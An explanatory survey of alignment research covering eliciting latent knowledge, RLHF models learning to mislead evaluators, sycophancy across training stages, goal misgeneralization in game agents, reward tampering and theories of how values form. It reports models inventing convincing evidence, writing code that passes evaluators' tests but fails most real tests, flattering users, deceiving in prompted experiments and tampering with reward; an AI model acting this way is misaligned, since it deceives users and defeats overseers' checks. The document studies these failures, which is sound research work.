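*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences would stop a thief, but others would let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

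To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The owners therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes where they can't.

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points the diamond occupies and reports where they are. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

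| What happens | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Gone | In the room |

Suppose people label 1,000 training scenes, and hidden tampering fools them in ten. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 990, so training favours the simulator. If every label were correct, the two would tie. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels and ask whether anything could then make training favour the translator. For each proposed method, they look for a counterexample, meaning any plausible situation in which training would still produce a bad reporter. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often.

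### Labelling harder scenes

One way to favour the translator is to add scenes that would fool an observer but that someone else can label correctly. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick the observers and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates these observers gets the scene wrong, but one that simulates someone thorough enough to check all 100 still gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

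AI assistants could try to teach people that physics, but gradient descent may find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them through anything resembling science. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds the way it does, which could take far more computation to train. They want a solution that adds little to the computation the original system needs, so the assistants could run out of computation before they have explained everything the predictor uses.

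A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, searches directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the picture that predicts best may not include the concepts "diamond" or "room", in which case a person who adopts it can't label the scenes.

### Penalising the simulator

If labels can't separate the two reporters, the developers could penalise some feature that only the simulator has. One candidate is complexity, since the simulator must encode a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a rule for each concept it reports. But with a large enough predictor, the simulator becomes the simpler of the two, because it stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translator's rules may get longer. A rule for counting the people in a room is fairly short if the predictor tracks solid bodies, longer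 if it tracks molecules, and longer still if it tracks atoms.

A penalty on computation looks more promising. The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the video from scratch. The penalty fails if reproducing a person's reasoning about the training scenes takes little computation, because that amount stays fixed while translating from a larger predictor takes more. Very hard inferences, such as reading an encrypted message, don't help, because neither reporter can make them. Christiano and colleagues still found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, since well-chosen scenes might give the translator a large enough advantage.

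The order in which the predictor works might also help. It usually has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show, so the developers could penalize a reporter for every step of the predictor's work that it relies on. But this penalty can favor the wrong reporter if a careful thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that predicts what people will believe therefore relies on fewer steps than one that reports what actually happens to the diamond.

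A translator also works with only one particular predictor, and it produces nonsense with a predictor that arranges its variables differently. The simulator works with many predictors because it needs only the actions and the video, and the developers could penalise it for working so widely. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by containing a description of the intended predictor and outputting nonsense whenever it is given any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a model of physics might if it had a vast number of atoms but only a few laws.

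The developers could instead compare answers about two nearly identical scenes, where tampering occurs in both but is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions the tampering only where it is visible is probably a simulator. A more elaborate simulator could pass this test by finding false answers that are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, but say that finding them might take more computation than answering truthfully.

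None of this shows that training would usually produce the simulator, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. But two practical considerations make the translator less likely than these arguments suggest. Real labels contain mistakes, and those that come from a judge's limited knowledge favour the simulator. During pretraining, a language model also learns to predict what people write, so it may already contain most of the simulator, and a penalty on complexity would then do little to discourage it.

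### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on human approval affects the people who judge its answers. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the feedback usually reaches the model through a reward model. The models studied had seven billion parameters and are now old, but few experiments have tested the question so directly.

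In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The model earned a reward for programs that passed the two simplest tests available, which imitated how the students checked programs.

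Training made evaluators approve more answers but barely changed how many were correct. The last two columns cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval, all answers | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
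| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model contradicted itself less, and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained model's answers as before, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

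When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports their view that the flawed reward caused the problem, but it doesn't show that the models knew the right answers and withheld them. A small model that fails a hard programming problem may be unable to solve it, and training could make its wrong answers more persuasive even if it never knew the right ones.

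The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a method that doesn't require programs labeled as right or wrong. It builds a probe from the difference in that activity between a true and a false answer to an unrelated question, whether the model is a helpful AI. Earlier researchers had used this method on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and their probe correctly ranked a flawed program against a sound one 99.3% of the time. On the models trained for approval, even an improved version did little better than chance. Bottman and Oblomkov's probes worked much better on models whose honest reports had collapsed, but those probes were trained on logic problems whose right answers a program could supply. When nobody can supply the right answers, a probe may fail because the model lacks the information or because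 the probe missed it, and researchers can't tell which.

### Agreement with the user

A user's stated opinion gives a model an easy clue to what its judge believes. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which people compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

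*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes how optimisation can enlarge such a bias. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher. Ideal training with a penalty of 0.5 per unit of drift would multiply the odds of agreement by *e*, raising agreement to 54%. The paper proposes the smallest change to the trained model that keeps sycophancy from exceeding its level before preference training, which is 30% in this example. This would prevent an increase but wouldn't remove the sycophancy already there.

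How sycophantic a model already is after pretraining matters a great deal, and the evidence conflicts. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later attempt didn't reproduce this on OpenAI's models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, therefore tested three families of models with a released copy from each stage of training. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view when choosing between two options, so 50% is neutral. The advice test measures habits such as validating users and accepting their assumptions. All figures are percentages.

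| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
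| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Much of the sycophancy in opinions and advice was already present after fine-tuning on example answers. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning with automatic checks, after preference training. So a model can become sycophantic by imitating agreeable text, without a judge rewarding agreement.

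Yang and colleagues also identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Preference data and fine-tuning data had similar average scores in two model families, and preference data scored higher in the third. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. That comparison is weak evidence about causes, since one preference example may change a model more than one fine-tuning example. In all three families, the answers that preference training favoured scored higher on average than the answers it disfavoured.

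These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the smaller models may have learned, by imitation, to agree in ways that people once rewarded. The three models are also small, and other language models did the scoring. Still, the study is strong evidence against the idea that removing preference training would remove most sycophancy.

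### When approval and accuracy share one number

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a model may learn to report what its judge believes, starting from the model's limited picture of what earns approval. They borrow the explanation from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, who study agents that can't represent the world correctly. Such an agent acts, observes the consequences, picks the view of the world that best fits them from those it can represent, and takes the action that is best under that view. Its actions determine which data it sees, so a mistaken view can lead to actions whose results keep supporting it.

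Let π(*a*) be the share of the time that the agent takes action *a*, *Q*(·|*a*) the true probabilities of the consequences, and $Q_\theta$ a model that the agent can represent. The agent ends up with the θ that minimises the average mismatch

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, D\big(Q(\cdot|a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot|a)\big)$$

where *D* is the standard measure of divergence between probabilities. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if an agent that always takes it learns a model that recommends it. Berk-Nash rationalizability is a looser condition. It covers every set of actions in which each one is the best response to some belief that the agent could learn from actions in the set. It therefore also covers behaviour that never settles down.

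In the simplest case, users make false claims and the agent either agrees or corrects them. Users approve of agreement with probability $p_A$ and of correction with probability $p_C$. The agent has only one number, θ, for how much agreement matters, and it assumes that agreement earns approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent a user who likes agreement and also values accuracy. If the agent agrees a share π of the time, the best-fitting number is

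$$\theta^* = \pi p_A + (1-\pi)(1-p_C)$$

θ* is the share of all occasions on which the agent either agreed with the user and won approval or corrected the user and failed to win it. The agent counts both outcomes as evidence that users want agreement, so it agrees when θ* is above 0.5 and corrects when θ* is below 0.5.

Suppose $p_A$ = 0.6 and $p_C$ = 0.8, so that correcting the user pays better. An agent that always agrees learns θ* = 0.6 and goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns θ* = 0.2 and goes on correcting. The tipping point is

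$$\pi^* = \frac{p_C - 0.5}{p_A + p_C - 1} = 0.75$$

An agent that has agreed more than 75% of the time will therefore keep agreeing, even though it would win more approval by correcting the user.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | What the agent does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Either, depending on its past behaviour |
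| 0.2 | 0.4 | Keeps switching |

In the last row, an agent that always agrees learns θ* = 0.2 and switches to correcting, while one that always corrects learns θ* = 0.6 and switches to agreeing. Neither action is an equilibrium, but both are rationalizable. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than agreement isn't enough. Users would have to approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

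That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the two approval rates add up to 1, which sets the threshold at one half. An agent that tried both actions and kept a separate estimate for each would correct the user whenever $p_C$ was higher. Separate estimates wouldn't help an agent that never tried correcting the user, since it would have no data about corrections.

### Prompted models and trained models

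In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu and colleagues tested six existing models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without training them. They prompted each model to maximise a "user satisfaction score" by choosing whether to agree with or correct claims such as that the earth is flat. The prompt listed the model's last ten choices and their scores. The researchers tried 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 choices for each.

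The results broadly followed the theory. When only corrections usually earned approval, the models reliably corrected users. When correcting and agreeing both usually earned approval, some runs kept agreeing. The models switched between the two most often when neither usually earned approval. But a player that repeats an action after approval and changes it after disapproval would also switch most in that last condition, without any false belief about users. In a second experiment, some models were told in the prompt that their chance of getting caught in a deception was below 10% and that they should rarely revise this estimate. They kept deceiving even when they were caught every time, which may show only that they followed the prompt.

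Xu and colleagues defend their method by citing theories in which a model that learns from its prompt approximates Bayesian updating. Even if such a model does, gradient training may not follow the same rule. Suppose again that the approval rates are 0.6 for agreement and 0.8 for corrections, and that the model agrees 90% of the time. The agent in the theory learns θ* = 0.56 and keeps agreeing. Under GRPO, the average reward would be about 0.62. Corrections would score 0.18 above that average and agreement 0.02 below, so training would on average make corrections more common.

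A network whose parameters tie agreement and accuracy closely together might behave more like the agent in the theory, but the experiments don't test this. Gradient training can also get stuck for the simpler reason that the model rarely produces corrections. If a model corrects users only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain a correction, so the model could stay sycophantic for a long time.

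## How stand-ins for the intended goal become values

A model that learned to agree with users because agreement usually brought approval may keep agreeing when nobody is there to approve. Agreement would then be one of the model's values, and also a stand-in, which is a feature that accompanied the intended outcome in training and that the model now pursues instead. Animals have many values of this kind. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, but people want food and warmth for their own sake, and some want them more than they want children.

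### Why creatures have tastes

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked why natural selection didn't simply produce creatures that want descendants and work out how to have them. They answered that creatures can't have the knowledge this would take. Someone who understood how vitamin A affects births could eat carrots for that effect. But building that knowledge into a brain would take a huge number of lucky mutations, and no creature has enough births to learn it by trial and error. A slightly stronger liking for carrots takes only a small mutation, and it spreads if creatures with it leave more descendants.

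Suppose half the foods a creature finds are nourishing and half are harmful. When the creature estimates whether a food is nourishing, it is right 60% of the time. If it judged by sweetness instead, it would be right 90% of the time, because nine in ten nourishing foods are sweet and nine in ten harmful ones aren't. It gains one unit by eating a nourishing food and loses one by eating a harmful one. The table compares two creatures over 100 foods, and the last column shows what happens if harmful sweet plants spread until judging by sweetness is right only 30% of the time.

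| | Follows its estimate | Follows sweetness | Follows sweetness after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishing foods eaten | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Harmful foods eaten | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Net gain | 10 | 40 | −20 |

If the errors of the two clues are independent, sweetness is right 86% of the time when they disagree, so the creature should ignore its own estimate and go by sweetness alone. But the creature doesn't know these percentages, and the effects of a meal may show up months later, mixed with the effects of every other meal. An inherited taste solves the problem without any learning. When the creature estimates that a sweet food isn't nourishing, it still gives the food a 40% chance of being nourishing, so eating seems to be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If sweetness itself gives a pleasure worth more than 0.2, the creature eats. An equally strong dislike of unsweet food keeps the creature from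 eating it when its estimate wrongly favors the food.

After the change, a sweet food that the creature judges not to be nourishing is nourishing only 22% of the time, but the creature still eats it because the pleasure is as strong as before. Natural selection would weaken the taste for sweetness over many generations, but not within this creature's lifetime.

Samuelson and Swinkels give a general condition. Let δ be the creature's estimate of how much an option raises its chance of success, Δ the true amount, and *y* the pleasure of the option itself, on a scale where success is worth 1. The creature takes the option when *y* + δ is above zero, and the best *y* satisfies

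$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

The creature should be undecided exactly when the option makes no difference on average. A pleasure of zero is best only if the creature already judges correctly in the cases where it is undecided. In one of the paper's examples, the true value averages *a* + *b*δ, so the best pleasure is *a*/*b*, or 0.2 when *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5. If the creature's estimates were less informative and *b* were 0.1, the best pleasure would be 1, as much as success itself. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't choose to go without blinking for more than a few seconds.

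The strength of a taste therefore reflects how badly the creature misjudges an option, which may have little to do with how important the option is. A creature that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. The best taste can also vary with the situation. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a hunt and poor information about the next famine, so he may do better if a steak within reach tempts him more than one he would have to hunt for.

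Stand-ins can become values even without poor reasoning. A draft of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) models an individual that reasons perfectly from what it can observe, such as where the prey is, and lacks only what a long evolutionary history has established, such as the value of fatty food. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, the individual acts as well as both sets of information together allow if it values offspring plus an extra term for its own actions. Such an individual would give up some expected offspring for more food.

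Both papers assume that natural selection produces the best tastes available, and neither tests this on real animals. But they show that valuing an intermediate thing can be the best arrangement for a creature that can't find out in time what its actions lead to.

### Costly objectives and cheap stand-ins

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes a similar argument about networks. It considers a network that does inner search, guided by an objective of its own. If θ stands for the network's parameters and π for its way of acting, then

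$$\theta^* = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \pi_\theta = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Training selects a network's parameters by how well its actions score on the developers' objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, but the network chooses those actions by its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training never compares the two objectives directly. For example, a cleaning robot might value the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well and scores well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but it may later find that it can collect more by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant.

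Training can favor a stand-in because the intended objective takes too much computation to use. The paper gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can reach the same conclusion much more quickly.

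Suppose a network can do 100 units of calculation before it acts. Working out what the intended objective requires takes 60 units, and the remaining 40 are enough to find a plan that earns 70% of the available reward. Using a stand-in takes only 5 units, and planning with the other 95 would earn 90% if the stand-in were always right. Even if its mistakes reduce that by a twentieth, the network earns 85.5%, so training favours the stand-in. Ordinary training doesn't penalise computation, but a network of fixed size can do only so much, and any calculation it uses to work out the objective is unavailable for planning. The paper adds that penalising running time might make inner search less likely, but would also push any network that still searched towards stand-ins that need less computation.

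The intended objective may also take longer to describe. An animal can value food and avoid pain using signals close to its senses, but to value its genes it would need an inborn model of DNA. Each intended objective also has many possible stand-ins, so some are probably simpler, and gradient descent is biased toward simplicity. The difference in length depends on what the network can learn from its input. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from AI systems, so the intended objective may add little to what it already represents. The argument from description length is therefore weaker for a language model than for a network whose only input is a game screen, although the intended objective could still take a lot of computation to apply.

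Networks may also learn stand-ins before they learn the intended goal. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts currently do. Knowing how to get dust into the bag helps immediately, but knowing how the dust in the bag relates to a clean house helps only a network that can already collect dust. The paper predicts that networks will become good at pursuing stand-ins before they become aligned with the intended goal, if they ever do.

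More informative training data doesn't necessarily determine whether a network comes to value the intended goal or a stand-in for it. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a network that values pressing the button and one that values light both press it as often as they can, so they get the same reward.

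These arguments concern networks that do inner search, but a network can pursue a stand-in without searching. Experimenters have trained many networks that pursue stand-ins.

### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralization. This occurs when an agent (here a network that plays a game) keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

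The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so this is another case of underdetermination. The agent didn't ignore the coin completely, since it missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere.

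Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. In tests, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within an area near the corner. These agents still relied on the corner unless that area was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training established whether colour or shape mattered.

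An agent can learn to pursue a stand-in that matches the reward only imperfectly. In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn points, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were nearly always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held.

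Langosco and colleagues also found two different stand-ins in one CoinRun agent. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, whereas an actor aiming for the wall would have stopped.

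To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, researchers estimated the probability that a path came from something heading for a particular place rather than from an aimless rule. In a simple grid, this probability was above 99.9% for a path to the goal's old location and 7% for the path of a program that had memorised its moves and got stuck. The measure takes too much computation to use in complicated environments.

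### Rare cases that tell goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when imperfect training allows a stand-in to survive. They treat training as a satisficer, meaning it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.02, and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner earns at most 0.01 less than the best policy on average, so training may stop there. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes the agent meets later, and going to the corner loses more than 0.5 in each of those, its average loss is more than 0.45.

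This theorem concerns what imperfect training permits, and gradient descent may do better. In CoinRun, 2% of levels made a large difference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training for minimax regret instead. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a given maze. An adversary picks the mazes where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner, so mazes that were rare in training become common. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the best possible worst-case regret would also be within ε of the best result in any mixture of mazes. Existing methods only approximate minimax regret. In the researchers' tests, these methods produced fewer corner-seeking agents than ordinary training but didn't eliminate them.

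The method requires someone who can build the revealing cases and reward the right behaviour in them. This is easy when the goal is cheese, but it would be much harder when the intended outcome differs from the judge's opinion of it, because nobody can label those cases reliably.

### How earlier training shapes later values

Most models go through several stages of training, often with different rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how the order of these stages affects an agent's preferences. The researchers trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to find another, such as a black ring, which produced 108 agents. They then put two objects in a maze, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They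 tested 276 pairs of objects, each in 100 mazes.

The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They estimated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object was chosen more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those pairs, so the agents had in effect acquired fairly consistent rankings of the objects, even though each was trained to find only one.

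These agents generalised more by shape than by colour, whereas the agent that preferred the yellow gem had generalised by colour. This suggests that the stand-in an agent learns depends on details such as the network and the objects, and that a developer would have trouble guessing it in advance.

Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer led to reward, and they affected what the agents learned next. When both goals were red, the agents came to value red more in the second stage, and valued the new shape much less than if the colour had also been new. Red already led them to the goal, so the new shape added little. Swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could greatly change the final preferences.

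Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their method replaces the network with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. It predicted the preferences well, including for types of training sequence that they hadn't used to fit it. The results of training are hard to guess, but at least in small mazes they follow regularities that researchers can measure.

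### Does a model come to value reward itself?

Unlike those agents, which had no information about being in training, a language model may have a great deal, so it could represent the reward and pursue it directly. No other stand-in fits the training record better, because training by definition reinforces getting reward. An extreme result would be reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that this can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

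A model's behaviour may not show whether it values reward for its own sake. Suppose an agent breaks into another computer during a test to find out how the test is scored. The agent may value the score itself, but it might do the same if it wanted a good score only as a means to something else.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in his essay *Value systematization*, objects that a desire for reward has no clear meaning once training stops. He expects further development to favour values that apply in more situations. Paul Christiano has replied that a model could care about reward only in the episodes that training will use. Ngo answers that "used in training" is a messy idea. For example, developers may use an episode for one kind of training and not another, or the model's own actions may affect whether they use it. His objection makes reward unlikely to be what a model ultimately values,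 but a model could still pursue reward while training continues.

One could test this account by giving a model a safe and undetectable way to raise its own score without doing the task. The model would need to understand the opportunity and believe that the score still affected its training. If it reliably declined, reward would probably not be what it values.

### Many tendencies, each with its own triggers

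The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope expect something less unified. Under their shard theory, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run in similar situations. In their example, a baby first learns to grab juice it can see. Later it happens to turn around, sees juice and drinks it, and so learns to turn around when it believes there is juice behind it. After many such steps, the baby has a cluster of juice-seeking habits, called a shard, that influences its plans only when juice seems available. Other shards form around other rewards, and the baby's behaviour depends on which are active.

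The key-collecting agent seems to be an example of a stand-in becoming a value. Seeing keys, even in a picture, prompted it to try to collect them, because doing so had usually led to reward. It did this whether or not there was a chest to open.

Ngo and other critics complain that shard theory offers little explanation of its most important step, how reflexes turn into tendencies that plan and bargain with one another. Without that explanation, almost any pattern of behaviour could fit some collection of shards.

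The account would be hard to defend if a single ranking of outcomes predicted a model's choices equally well across very different situations. Brown and Young's scores come close to such a ranking, but all their tests were mazes with two objects, so the situations hardly varied.

### Merging values into principles

Ngo expects a model to start with many separate values and then merge some of them through value systematization, which he defines as learning to represent old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main human example is the utilitarian, who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and comes to care mostly about total welfare. This process can make a model better or worse. A model that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power in general, while one that values obedience and human morality might come to value whatever people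 would have wanted under ideal conditions.

Ngo thinks simplicity bias pushes values to merge, while conservatism, a tendency to preserve existing values, works against this. Gradient descent is somewhat conservative because it changes a network slowly. He calls the opposite of merging value concretization. If a model that values resources trains only where money is the sole resource, valuing money earns just as much reward as valuing resources, and the broader value may disappear.

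In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis gives the model a more active part in forming its values. The model begins with many rules of thumb, each aimed at a stand-in for the intended goal. A rule for playing chess, for instance, aims only at winning the game, regardless of why winning was worthwhile. Training then adds a general ability to search for plans. Pointing this search directly at the reward would lower performance, because it would bypass what the rules have captured. Gradient descent takes only steps that help immediately, so the rules direct the search instead. The model then uses the search to work out what each rule is for, and gradually combines the rules' aims into one objective.

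He argues that the model is under pressure to finish reconciling its aims because conflicting aims waste effort and leave it open to exploitation. But a conflict does no harm until the model encounters a situation that exposes it, and a person with circular preferences may never encounter one. The argument also assumes that training builds a general search procedure, which is disputed.

Simple values can make everything else more complicated, which is a problem for Ngo's version. Someone who cares only about total welfare has simple values but will find it very hard to work out what to do. Ngo acknowledges this and thinks the theory needs a better definition of simplicity. He also points out that people rarely try to systematise their taste in food, and that large networks may need to simplify less than human brains do.

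The three accounts make different predictions about a coding model that earned reward for passing tests:

| New situation | It values reward | It has many separate tendencies | It has merged its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can change its score without being caught | Changes it | Depends on how closely this resembles tricks that paid in training | Depends on the principle it has reached |
| It is sure that nobody will ever score the work | No clear prediction | Works much as before if the task looks familiar | Follows the principle |
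| Two of its habits conflict in an unfamiliar task | Does what it expects to score best | Rewording the task may reverse the choice | Makes the same choice however the task is worded |

The last row suggests a test of merging that researchers could repeat at different points in training. If models became more capable and reasoned at length about such conflicts, but their choices still flipped with the wording, that would be evidence against Ngo and Ruthenis's view. Consistent choices would be harder to interpret, because a model could be consistent from the start, as Brown and Young's agents nearly were, without having merged anything.

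## How fine-tuning changes the values a model already has

Fine-tuning changes values that a language model has already begun to form. The model's pretraining text includes the words of careful doctors, swindlers and villains in novels, and a model that predicts this text well can write like any of them. Developers then fine-tune it to write like a helpful assistant. Further fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change its values by making it more likely to write like a different character, which may be easier than teaching the assistant to behave differently in only one kind of situation.

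A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a score measures how strongly the model leans towards bad advice, and two parameters control it:

$$s_{\text{medical}} = 3g + m, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = 3g$$

Here *g* is a general tendency to give bad advice, which pretraining has already connected to answers on every topic, and *m* is an exception for medicine. Both start at zero. The fine-tuning examples are all bad medical answers, and fitting them requires a medical score of 2. Each gradient step moves *g* three times as far as *m*, so training ends at *g* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.2. This raises the score on every other topic by 1.8, although none of the examples were about those topics.

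Learning the exception alone (*g* = 0, *m* = 2) would fit the examples equally well, but the parameters would have to move about three times as far. If the examples also included good answers on other topics, these would keep *g* at zero, and training would learn the exception. The result depends on the factor of 3, so whether it applies to real models depends on whether they contain such a general tendency and how strongly it affects their answers.

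### Stated values from stage to stage

Bhatia and colleagues repeatedly measured the values of pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with three to eight billion parameters, while fine-tuning them. They used either WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts reflect the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values is a side effect.

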